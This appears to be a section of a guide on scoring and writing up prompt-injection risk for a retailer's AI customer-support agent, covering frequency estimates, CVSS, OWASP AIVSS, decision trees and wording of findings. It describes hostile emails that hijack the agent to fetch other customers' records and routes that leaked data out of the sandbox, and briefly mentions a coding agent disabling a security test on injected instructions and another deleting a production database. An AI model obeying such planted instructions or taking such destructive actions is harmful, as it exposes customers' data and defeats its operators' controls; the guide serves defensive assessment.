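The Open Group's position is that a result can't be more precise than its least precise input, and that a wide range containing the true value is better than a narrow one that misses it. The assessor should therefore report "about once in ten years, and possibly as often as three times in four years", and keep figures like 0.0264 in the working notes.

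A colleague who rates the same risk "medium" has also assumed something about how often attackers try, but hasn't written it down, so nobody can correct it. If the calculation is written out, the fraud team can dispute the six without disputing the rest. The retailer won't know soon whether "once in ten years" was right, but within a few months it can check how many hostile emails arrived and how many days the gateway spent in pass-through mode.

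A range whose top is more than 300 times its bottom is harder to defend. The Open Group considers an estimate precise enough when more precision wouldn't change the decision. The retailer's next decision is which repairs to make, so it needs to compare the risk with and without each one. The number of campaigns and the chance that an attacker gains control of the model multiply the risk equally under every option, so they cancel out of the comparison.

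The table compares two repairs. The first closes the six routes the tester found. The second moves the record limit from the gateway into the database, so one fault can no longer disable both limits. For the second repair, the assessor assumes that the gateway and the database each have a separate 5% chance of being misconfigured.

| Repair | Disclosures a year, one route tried | Disclosures a year, five routes tried |
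|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Close the six known routes | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Move the record limit to the database | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Moving the limit helps more than closing the routes against an attacker who tries one route, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who tries five unless the retailer also closes the routes. Either repair alone leaves a substantial risk, and the two together remove most of it, whether the retailer faces two campaigns a year or 20. The estimate of 0.003 is too optimistic because it assumes that no attacker will ever find a seventh route. The assessor would replace it after testing the repaired system, but the retailer doesn't need a better figure to order both repairs.

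## Giving the finding a severity score

Together, the two repairs would cut the retailer's expected disclosures from about 0.09 a year to 0.003. But the security team that schedules the work sorts its queue by severity score, a number from 0 to 10, rather than by yearly frequency. So the assessor also has to score the finding and decide how far the gateway, the sandbox and the alert should lower the score. The common scoring systems treat such controls very differently.

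### CVSS and the controls at one site

Most published software flaws carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. In version 4.0, specified in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the Base metrics describe the flaw itself: how an attacker reaches it, what the attacker needs beforehand, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The analyst picks a value for each of 11 metrics, and a calculator turns the choices into a score. FIRST wants the Base score to reflect the reasonable worst case across all the places where people run the software, so it tells analysts to leave out any one site's firewall filters and access lists.

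Those defences belong in the Environmental metrics, which the organisation running the software fills in. Most of them are copies of the Base metrics that the analyst can overwrite. In FIRST's example, a flaw in a service that normally runs with administrator privileges has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. At a site that runs the service with reduced privileges, the analyst may set all three to low. The analyst can also raise a value where a site is weaker than usual. The remaining Environmental metrics record how much the organisation cares about losing confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they default to high.

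For the retailer's disclosure finding, the assessor treats the agent, the gateway and the customer database as one system. An outsider can attack it by email without an account or help from an employee, and can read all the customer records but not change them. This gives a Base score of 8.7, which is High. If the retailer capped each session at 50 records and the tester couldn't get past the cap, the assessor could lower the confidentiality impact to low, and the score would fall to 6.9, at the top of the Medium band. With no impact, the score would be 0. The tester currently has two open routes past the record limit, so the score stays at 8.7.

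CVSS leaves out much of what the retailer measured. FIRST excludes the number of attempts from its measure of attack complexity, so an agent that obeys one hostile email in 200 can get the same value as one that obeys them all. An analyst might record the model's unpredictability under another metric, for attacks that work only some of the time, but that would lower the score only slightly. FIRST also excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost from the scope of CVSS, so leaks of 6,000 and 400,000 records both count as a high loss of confidentiality.

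The Environmental metrics can change a score substantially. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which maintains the standard, starts with a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device and scores 9.3. A firewall lowers the score to 8.7. Adding intrusion prevention, tighter privileges and several other controls lowers it to 1.0, or to 0.1 if nobody has reported an exploit. The example credits controls more freely than an assessor should, including a sandbox for opening documents, even though exploiting the flaw doesn't require anyone to open one.

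The guide recommends validating controls before changing any values, and says management may need to approve the change. It then lets an organisation with a policy of encrypting all its computers lower the confidentiality impact in bulk, which gives credit for a policy. Even if the retailer's database were fully encrypted, a hijacked agent could still read it, because the gateway fetches the records in readable form.

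Readers can't tell from a bare "8.7" whether anyone considered the site's controls. FIRST therefore asks people to label the score CVSS-B when it uses only Base metrics and CVSS-BE when it includes Environmental ones, adding a T if it also reflects threat intelligence about exploits.

### OWASP's formula for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, has built a score for agents on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to 19 March. It was still the current version in July, according to Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*. The formula is

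$$\text{AIVSS} = (B + U) \times M,$$

where *B* is the CVSS 4.0 base score, *U* is an uplift for what the agent can do, and *M* is a mitigation factor. The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10:

$$U = (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T.$$

To get *F*, the assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten traits, such as acting without human approval, keeping memory between sessions and working with other agents. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are plain sentences, which anyone can copy.

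In OWASP's tool-misuse case, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that faces the internet. The agent has access to internal code-generation tools and uses them to infect the company's systems. The base score is 9.4 and the ten traits add up to 9.0, so

$$U = 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.97 \approx 0.52,$$

and the total is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9. OWASP publishes the result without any credit for controls. The other two scores in the table's third column follow from its mitigation factors.

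The retailer's agent scores 5.0 on the ten traits. It gets full marks for paying refunds without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and keeping notes between cases. It gets half marks for its tools, its use of context, its unpredictability and its incomplete logs, and zero for the other three traits. With a base score of 8.7, the uplift is 0.63.

| Controls | *M* | OWASP's tool misuse | Retailer's disclosure |
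|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or ineffective | 1.00 | 9.9 (Critical) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Partial | 0.83 | 8.2 (High) | 7.7 (High) |
| Strong | 0.67 | 6.6 (Medium) | 6.3 (Medium) |

The ten traits have little effect on the score of a serious flaw. Scoring the retailer's agent 0 on every trait would lower its total only from 9.3 to 8.7, while the choice of mitigation factor can move it by three points. The traits matter most when the base score is low. In another of OWASP's cases, an attacker slowly shifts an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1 and the final score is 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy or memory in that case, because fixing the original flaw would barely change the final score.

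Westcott doubts that many organisations can use the formula. He works for Spektion, which sells a rival approach based on watching software as it runs. He says AIVSS needs a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, but OWASP worked out base scores for ten invented scenarios, so an assessor can score a flaw without one. His stronger argument is that the scores need frequent updating. OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 555 releases between January and mid-July. If only 3% of them changed the risk, its users would have had to rescore a single flaw more than 15 times.

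### The floor of 0.67

The lowest mitigation factor is 0.67, so no set of controls can take more than a third off the score. OWASP set this limit because, in its view, agents behave in ways that even validated controls can't fully anticipate or suppress. It calls the value a "provisional anchor" that its designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their controls work.

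The caution has some justification. The people who ran the retailer's sandbox thought it had one connection to the outside, and the tester found another. If assessors could set the factor to 0.05, they would often be wrong.

But OWASP's reason concerns the risk that agents add, while the factor applies to the whole score. In the tool-misuse case, the agent's traits contribute 0.52 of the 9.92 points. A floor on that part alone would preserve about 0.35 points, but the formula preserves 6.6. Nearly all of that comes from the ordinary technical severity, which CVSS would let an analyst reduce to almost nothing.

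The floor is hardest to defend when a control removes the route altogether. Suppose the retailer takes the customer database away from the agent, and an employee looks up the orders instead. The agent can no longer disclose other customers' records, however thoroughly someone hijacks it, yet the formula with strong controls still gives 6.3. Entering a base score of 0 doesn't solve the problem, because the uplift then fills the larger gap:

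$$(0 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.97) \times 0.67 \approx 3.2.$$

The formula gives a Low score to something that can't happen, and without the mitigation factor the score would be 4.9, which is Medium. So an assessor should close a finding when its route is gone, check that the route stays gone, and use the formula only for routes that are still open.

Others at OWASP are more optimistic about controls. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders telling developers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". A company that achieved this would still reduce its AIVSS score by only a third.

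The factor also causes trouble in the other direction. Multiplying the maximum score of 10 by 0.67 gives 6.7, so every High or Critical finding is rated Medium if it sits behind strong controls. A security team that works only on High and Critical findings will never look at findings behind strong controls, even when a single careless change would make them catastrophic again.

### What counts as a control, and why not to average

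An assessor who knows nothing about the controls must use a factor of 1.00. OWASP allows credit only for mitigations the assessor can show are effective and validated, because mitigations around agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. Under the retailer's evidence grades, a control that is only claimed or configured would get no credit. A rating of "Strong" requires controls that hold under real operating conditions, which in practice means someone has attacked them.

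The middle level, "partial", is less clear. OWASP's definition includes controls that nobody has validated against realistic misuse, which is hard to reconcile with its own default. The retailer's record limit has been tested. It refuses ordinary requests for other customers' records but has two known bypasses, so the assessor calls it partial and scores the disclosure finding 7.7. A stricter colleague could call a limit with a known bypass ineffective and report 9.3. The reader needs to know which factor the assessor chose, and why, more than the exact score.

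OWASP warns against averaging scores. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings, but the step from 5 to 6 needn't match the step from 9 to 10. An average also hides the worst finding. One finding at 9.3 and three at 3.0 average 4.6, which is Medium, and a team could lower its average further by reporting more trivial findings. OWASP says to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses from Medium to High.

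This warning also weakens the formula, because adding an uplift to an ordinal score and multiplying the sum by 0.67 makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. The one-third reduction in the score for strong controls therefore can't be read as a one-third reduction in risk.

### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids this arithmetic. The analyst answers a few questions from fixed lists, and the combination of answers determines the priority: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. OWASP is working on a version for agents, intended for use alongside the AIVSS bands.

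CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has drafted such a table in *AIVSS*, whose introduction is still a placeholder. The table classifies a flaw by whether attackers already use it, how independent the agent is, and how far the damage would spread. The agent's independence ranges from a "copilot" under human oversight, through a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one domain, to a "prime mover" that can direct other systems. The retailer's agent is a specialist because it pays refunds without oversight, so nine of the 27 combinations apply to it.

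| Exploitation | Damage contained | Damage significant | Damage critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public method | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

Prompt injection is a well-known method, and CERT/CC counts a widespread data breach as critical, so the disclosure finding is out-of-cycle, meaning the retailer should fix it before the next routine update. Controls affect the answer through the third question. If the record limit held, a hijacked session would reach only one customer's data, which CERT/CC gives as an example of contained damage, and the fix could wait for a routine update. No minimum rating prevents a good control from changing the decision.

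The draft has drawbacks too. In the middle row, the result stays the same even if an improvement reduces the damage from critical to significant, perhaps by cutting the likely leak from 400,000 records to 6,000. The table also has no rule about evidence, so an analyst could answer "contained" on the word of the engineer who built the gateway. The retailer's assessor follows OWASP's default and counts only controls that have passed a test.

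### Severity scales from model vendors

Model developers also rate flaws, mainly jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The rating rises with how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily attackers can find it. If the technique takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the rating is CJS-0, "Informational". Otherwise Anthropic may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

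The measure is relative to what attackers already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging program, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero. That rating is reasonable for a model developer, but the retailer's finding would probably also rate zero, since an attacker learns nothing about hacking from an email that makes the agent hand over customer records. An assessor who copied the vendor's "Informational" rating into the retailer's report would badly understate the finding's severity.

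The industry is developing a common scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of a framework from the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework uses four ratings from zero to three, much like Anthropic's axes. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. It also says that a jailbreak rated zero can still do harm and should be handled through ordinary security practice.

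0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for AI flaws, uses a weighted sum. A technique that works on three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and gives answers of 80% quality scores

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.95.$$

That formula gives 70% of the weight to how many vendors, models and subjects the technique works on. The retailer uses one model, and the formula does not include what that model can reach.

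Even for jailbreaks, researchers and laboratories disagree about severity ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors write that laboratories listen to researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide on their own when to fix them. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for these companies, so he sees the disputes from the researchers' side. A vendor's low rating may reflect such a dispute, so the retailer shouldn't treat it as independent evidence.

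### Choosing between a score and a scenario

A severity score helps someone with 300 findings decide which ten to read this week. Nobody is going to estimate yearly frequencies for all 300, and a rough order is much better than none. The retailer's three results agree well enough for this purpose, since a CVSS-B of 8.7, an AIVSS of 7.7 and an out-of-cycle priority all put the disclosure finding near the top of the queue. Scores also help where a contract or company policy ties a deadline to a severity band.

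The person deciding whether to pay for the repairs or accept the risk needs to know the scenario, including that the attack starts with an email, which limits fail together, how many customers' records could be disclosed, and roughly how often to expect a disclosure. After both repairs and a successful retest, the AIVSS score would fall only from 7.7 to 6.3, while the expected number of disclosures would fall about thirtyfold. A manager who saw only the scores might reasonably ask why the work had achieved so little.

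## Writing the finding

The security team uses a severity score to decide when to read a finding, but the retailer's response depends on the text. Whoever pays for the repairs probably won't open the test logs or check the arithmetic. The assessor has a page or two to explain what could happen, what evidence supports this, and what to do about it.

### The parts in order

| Part | What the assessor writes |
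|---|---|
| Scenario | Who could cause the harm, what they need, and the events that lead to a loss |
| Evidence | What the tests showed and, separately, what the assessor infers |
| Controls | Each control the estimate relies on, with its evidence grade |
| Likelihood | The chance of a loss over a stated period, with a range |
| Largest loss | The worst outcome if the controls work, and if they fail |
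| Confidence | How sound the evidence is and what would improve it |
| Fix | Who will change what, and by when |
| Owner | Who is responsible for the fix, and who decides about the risk until then |
| Reopening | The date or change that puts the finding out of date |

A budget holder can't tell from the label "prompt injection" how a finding affects customers or money. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, also reject labels such as "the model was fooled" as too vague. In their example, an assistant that ranks security alerts reads a web page where an outsider has put instructions, then marks a serious alert as harmless. They would report what the outsider could influence, what the assistant did, which business goal failed, and how often this happened over repeated trials. They would also run the same alert without the hostile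 text to check whether the text caused the wrong rating. Their scheme covers only failures that an attacker causes, so the retailer's assessor drops that condition for accidental refunds.

Labeling each claim helps separate what the tests showed from what the assessor infers. *ATOBench* (2026) instructs AI penetration testers to use "verified" for concrete proof, "suspected" for something plausible but unproven, and "rejected" for something the tests did not support. At the retailer, the tester has verified that the postcode search returns other customers' records, but still only suspects that an outsider could get them by email, because no test has run the whole attack.

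Assumptions need labels too. US intelligence analysts have to state any assumption their argument depends on, and what follows if it is wrong. The retailer's estimate assumes six attack campaigns a year. If there are 20, the expected number of disclosures rises from 0.09 a year to 0.30.

*Controls for agentic systems*, from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, calls for each control to specify what action to take, on what, by whom and by when. Its sample entries, such as one to add filters that detect prompt injection, leave out the person and the date. A general catalogue can't include these details, so the assessor has to add them when writing the fix.

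### Attempted and completed effects

OpenAI describes a coding agent assigned to fix a bug. Text in the code repository tells it to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent tries to comply, but the repository's rules block both changes. A report that the agent disabled a security test would be false, and a report of "no impact" would omit that it followed a stranger's instructions.

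The retailer's assessor uses a different verb for each step. In response to three of the 600 test emails, the agent *asked for* other customers' records. The tester *received* such records through two functions, using the agent's identity. The tester also *sent out* 1,000 records from a file already in the sandbox. "The tester stole customer data by email" would combine these three separate results into an attack that nobody has observed.

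Evidence that an effect occurred should come from the place where it would occur, because the gateway logged a successful block even when a name lookup had already leaked data.

Automated testing tools often report only the attempt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that rates severity by the type of attack goal and how completely the target complied. Its findings include the prompt, the response and tags for various standards, but no field for the controls around the model. A chatbot with no tools and an agent that can issue refunds could therefore get the same rating for the same reply. The assessor can use such a rating as evidence that the model complies with attacks, but not as the severity of the finding.

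### Words for likelihood

Intelligence analysts also have to describe uncertain events to people who must act on them. In the UK, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the wording and explains it in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). In the US, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

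| UK yardstick | Chance | US directive | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
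| Almost certain | about 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the UK intelligence community's scale and "unlikely" on the US one, so an assessor who uses these words has to say which scale they come from.

The retailer's estimate is a frequency, so the assessor first converts it to a chance. If disclosures happen independently at a steady rate of 0.09 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is

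$$1 - e^{-0.09} \approx 0.086,$$

or about 9%. That is "very unlikely" on the US scale and falls in a gap on the UK one. The lowest and highest reasonable frequencies, 0.002 and 0.73, give chances of 0.2% and 52%. No single word covers that range, which runs from the bottom of the US scale to "roughly even chance".

PHIA prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look too precise, and most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. But readers supply their own numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official numbers in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it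 only to 39%, and fewer than half the readers with the link opened the table. A glossary at the back of a security report would probably help readers just as little.

The word "possible", common in security reports, is especially unreliable. A review of 20 studies, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found broad agreement on the meaning of most of 52 probability expressions, but not "possible". Individuals can differ widely even when groups agree on average. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave numbers ranging from 2 to 50 for "possible" and from 8 to 64 for "likely".

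Words for probability can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate a risk. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put the risk at 18% on average, while those who saw the number put it at 2.1%. But according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people most often connect "unlikely" with things that never happen. When a finding includes both a word and a number, their order also matters. In one experiment, readers of "unlikely (20% chance)" tended towards extreme answers, while readers of "20% chance (unlikely)" erred about equally in both directions.

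The retailer's assessor therefore puts the number first and writes "about a 9% chance (very unlikely) in the next twelve months". For readers who dislike percentages, the assessor adds that if 100 retailers ran this agent for a year, about nine would lose customer data this way.

### Confidence is a separate statement

Likelihood describes the event, and confidence describes the evidence behind the estimate. An assessor can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but separating them may not be enough to prevent confusion. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) found that people confused the two, including the 41 intelligence analysts in the study. A manager may easily read "low confidence" as "low risk".

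Labels such as "moderate confidence" also need definitions. According to the National Intelligence University, the US directive required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies used them inconsistently. PHIA rates confidence on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. It also asks analysts to explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. That explanation is more useful than the label because it helps the retailer decide what to measure next.

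### When to write flatly

Assessors should hedge rates and untested steps, but they can state many facts about permissions outright. If a tester successfully uses an agent's credential to delete a backup made for the test, the assessor should write "This credential can delete backups". Writing "The credential may have excessive permissions" would give its owner a reason to delay fixing it. At PocketOS, where a coding agent wiped the production database, "this token can delete the production volume" was true from the day the team created the token, regardless of what anyone expected the model to do.

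A finding that flatly denies a risk is harder to justify, because 20 failed attempts don't show that no route exists. A denial is safe when the system's design rules out every route. Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's list of tools, since the agent can't use a tool it doesn't have. He adds that agents with a browser or a command line are riskier, because they can delete things without a dedicated tool.

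The retailer's agent can't run commands. Its assessor can write "The agent cannot delete customer records" after checking that none of the gateway's nine functions deletes anything and that the gateway's database account has no permission to delete. The account's permissions are the better evidence because they still apply when the gateway is in pass-through mode.

### Four findings rewritten

All four bad findings are invented, and all concern the retailer's agent.

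> Critical: company-wide compromise. We hijacked the support agent with a single email. An attacker could use the agent to take control of every system in the company.

The tester has one refund to show for this claim. The rewrite describes that refund and how far the loss could go:

> Anyone who can email the support inbox can try to obtain refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. One test email with hidden instructions produced a $100 refund. Nobody has measured how often such emails work, so this finding gives no yearly likelihood. Tests confirmed that the payment system refuses refunds above $100 and refuses the 51st refund of the day. Finance reviews refunds once a week, so an attacker could take up to $35,000 before anyone looked. The tester didn't try to reach payroll or the office network, so this finding doesn't cover them. Confidence that the attack can work is high because the test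 email produced a refund. By 18 December 2026, the payments manager will make the system refuse a refund unless the carrier has reported a lost parcel or the warehouse has scanned a return. Finance will review refunds daily from the same date. The finding reopens if either refund limit changes.

The opposite error can be a single verb:

> Informational. The agent runs in a sandbox, which prevents data theft.

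"Prevents" is a claim about every attack, including those that nobody has tried. Podala Narasimha avoids this in his design for agents on Kubernetes. After listing the layers that malicious code would have to defeat, he names what remains, a flaw in the isolation software itself. The assessor can be just as specific about the retailer's sandbox:

> A hijacked agent can send customer data out of the sandbox. The tester tried 20 ways to move invented customer records to an outside account, and four worked. An upload to the parcel carrier's website carried 1,000 records at once. An image address in a draft carried about 20, a name lookup carried one or two, and a refund note carried one. The gateway refused all six direct connections to sites that aren't on the allowlist (attacked). The container is set up to isolate the agent from its host (configured), but nobody has tried to break out. The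 tester chose the 20 routes, so others may exist, and 4 in 20 is not an attacker's success rate. The disclosure finding gives the yearly likelihood and the largest loss, because an attacker must first hijack the agent and obtain the records. Confidence is high that the four routes are open and low that they are the only ones. The infrastructure manager will close all four routes by 18 December 2026, and the tester will then try new variations. Adding a site to the allowlist reopens the finding.

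Now suppose that, before the 600-email test, a contractor had sent the agent 20 emails copied from a public list of attacks. All of them failed, and the contractor reported:

> Prompt injection: tested. No issues found.

The retailer's agent follows the instructions in about one hostile email in 200, so a test of 20 emails would find no successful attack about 90% of the time. Twenty failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% per email.

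What the contractor was looking for also affects the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they kept the attacking model and its method the same and changed only the written instructions. Instructions that included examples of harm went with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm went with lower ones. The attackers were AI models, so human testers may respond differently. But the instructions limit what any test can find, and the researchers consider results uninterpretable without them. The rewrite therefore includes the contractor's instructions:

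> It is not yet known how easily an outsider can hijack the support agent by email. On 3 November 2026, a contractor sent the agent 20 emails from a public list of attacks, with the instruction "try to make it look up another customer". None succeeded, but the contractor didn't adapt the emails to the agent's replies or test attachments, delivery instructions typed at checkout, the agent's saved notes, or refunds. Emails like these could still succeed up to 14% of the time, so the test does not support an estimate of yearly likelihood or give a reason to relax any other control. Until a better test exists, the retailer should assume that a hostile email can control the agent and that the largest loss is all 400,000 customer records. Confidence in the agent's resistance is low. The head of security testing will run an adaptive test of 600 emails by 20 November. A new model, prompt or tool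 makes both tests out of date.

The last bad finding contains no error, because it contains almost no claim:

> Logging may have limitations that could affect the response to some incidents. Management may want to consider a review.

Nobody could prove this wrong, and nobody could act on it. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The tester's drill supports a much more definite finding:

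> After a data leak, the retailer would probably fail to warn some of the customers affected. In the drill on 17 November 2026, the on-call engineer used the gateway's log to list the customers whose records the agent had read. The list had 5,820 names, but the tester's own record had 6,000, so 3% of the entries were missing from the log. Eight sessions were writing to the log at once, which probably caused the loss, but the tester hasn't repeated the drill with one session. Confidence is high that entries went missing but low that 3% is typical, because this was a single drill. The problem matters only after a leak, and the disclosure finding gives the likelihood of one. In the worst case, the retailer could never identify everyone affected by a leak. By 18 December, the gateway manager will make sessions write in turn and number every entry so that gaps are visible. The tester will then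 repeat the drill. The finding reopens if the log software changes or more than eight sessions run at once.

### The retailer's finding in full

The assessor's main finding concerns the disclosure of customer records.

> **An outsider can use the support inbox to obtain other customers' records.** The assessor scored this finding on 1 December 2026 at CVSS-B 8.7 and AIVSS 7.7, with partial credit for controls, and its priority is out-of-cycle. An outsider with no account and no help from staff emails hidden instructions to the support agent, which follows them, obtains records of customers who have nothing to do with the email, and sends the data out by a route that no employee approves. In tests with invented customers, testers who adapted their attacks sent 600 emails, and three made the agent ask for other customers' records (0.5%, with a 95% range of 0.1% to 1.5%). Using the agent's own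 access, a tester tried 20 ways past the gateway's record limit, and two worked: the postcode search and the function that links an email to a customer account. The tester also tried 20 ways to send data out of the sandbox, and four got past the allowlist. No test ran the whole attack, but the assessor expects the steps to work together, because a hidden instruction can name the open routes. The retailer knows of no real attack but hasn't searched its old email for one. The record limit and the allowlist both depend on the gateway, which ran for 18 days last year in a mode that checks neither. The alert and the on-call engineer were tested in one drill, on a weekday afternoon. The employee who checks replies stopped 12 of 40 planted leaks but gets no credit here, because the data can leave by other routes. The chance of at least one disclosure in the next twelve months is about 9% (very unlikely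 on the US intelligence scale, 5–20%), and the lowest and highest reasonable inputs give less than 1% and about 50%. This estimate assumes six campaigns of 50 emails a year and an attacker who tries one route past each control. The chance rises to about 37% if the attacker tries five routes, or to about 34%, even with one route, if someone finds an email that the model always obeys. If the alert fails, the agent can copy all 400,000 customer records in about 33 hours. If the response goes as it did in the drill, the loss is about 6,000 records and $250,000, including the chance of a fine or lawsuit. The assessor has high confidence that the six routes are open, because the tester used them, but low confidence in the yearly figure, because nobody has counted real attacks. Searching the inbox for hostile emails would improve that figure most. By 11 December, the gateway manager will cap each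 email session at 50 customer records, and the database manager will cap the gateway's account at 2,000 a day. By 18 December, the gateway manager and the infrastructure manager will close the six routes, and by 29 January 2027 the database manager will move the record limit into the database. The tester will attack the system again after each step. The head of engineering is responsible for the repairs, and the chief operating officer decides whether the agent keeps its access to customer records until they are finished. The finding expires on 29 January 2027, but it reopens earlier if the agent gets a new model version, tool or data source, if the allowlist gains a site, or if anyone puts the gateway in pass-through mode.

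In a real report, each job title would have a person's name beside it.

The session cap comes first because it is a quick change that cuts the number of records lost in one hijacked session from 6,000 to 50. The cap doesn't make a disclosure less likely, so the probability stays at 9% until the other repairs are done. The cost of a disclosure would also fall proportionally less than the number of records. Notices and support would cost $750 instead of $90,000, but the retailer would still pay about $60,000 for investigators and lawyers.

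The daily cap is meant to limit an attacker who starts many sessions. An ordinary day of 1,000 emails uses about 1,000 records, so a cap of 2,000 leaves room for busy days.

### Making the decision hard to forget

Some security staff will object that careful wording lets managers ignore a risk. Managers fund repairs when they read "full compromise", but can put them off until next year when they read "about 9%". The objection is partly right, because people readily hear "unlikely" as "won't happen". The 9% also covers only one year. If the retailer changed nothing for five years, the chance of at least one disclosure would reach about 36%.

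Exaggeration has its own cost. Once the manager's engineers point out that the agent can't reach payroll, the manager has a reason to doubt the open routes too. A better answer is to leave the estimate accurate and make it difficult to accept the risk without noticing. Clinton advises reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve an agent, instead of producing a verdict. The retailer's chief operating officer could sign this:

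> I have read the finding of 1 December 2026, including the 9% and 34% estimates and the possible loss of all 400,000 records. I accept this risk from 11 December 2026 to 29 January 2027, provided that the 50-record and 2,000-record caps are on and the alert reaches the on-call engineer. If either condition fails, or the finding reopens, the agent loses access to customer records, and employees look up orders until I or my successor signs again.

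The signature covers one version of the finding, so nobody can later apply it to a different agent. The finding's last sentence matters most, because without it the acceptance could expire while the agent carried on as before. The retailer should also ask whoever renews an acceptance to write down what has changed, and send a second renewal to someone more senior, because people can approve renewals as automatically as they approve permission prompts.

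Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change faster than that. The retailer therefore reassesses risk in response to events as well as on set dates, and repeats only the work that each event makes out of date.

| Event | What is out of date | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or settings | The 0.5% per email and the 9% a year | Repeats the adaptive email test and reviews what the agent does with its existing tools |
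| New or changed tool | The results for the record limit | Tests the tool alone and with the others |
| New data source | The largest loss, and the list of people who can influence the agent | Updates the map and the scenario list |
| New site on the allowlist | The results for outbound traffic | Tests whether an outsider's account on that site can receive data |
| Gateway put in pass-through mode | The 5% chance of a gateway fault | Stops the agent until the checks are back on, then recalculates |
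| More than six campaigns found within a year | The number of attacks | Recalculates the yearly estimate |

A new model belongs in the table even when nothing else changes. Anthropic's agent, for example, began asking another agent for code after an upgrade. The retailer may not have to switch the agent off for every upgrade, though. The 34% estimate already assumes that the model obeys every campaign, so if the chief operating officer is willing to accept that figure, the acceptance could allow two weeks for new tests. Without such a clause, the agent loses its access on the day of the upgrade.

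A single hostile email should not end the risk acceptance, because any outsider could then switch the agent off by sending one. Instead, the retailer counts such emails, and the count gradually replaces the assessor's guess of six campaigns a year.
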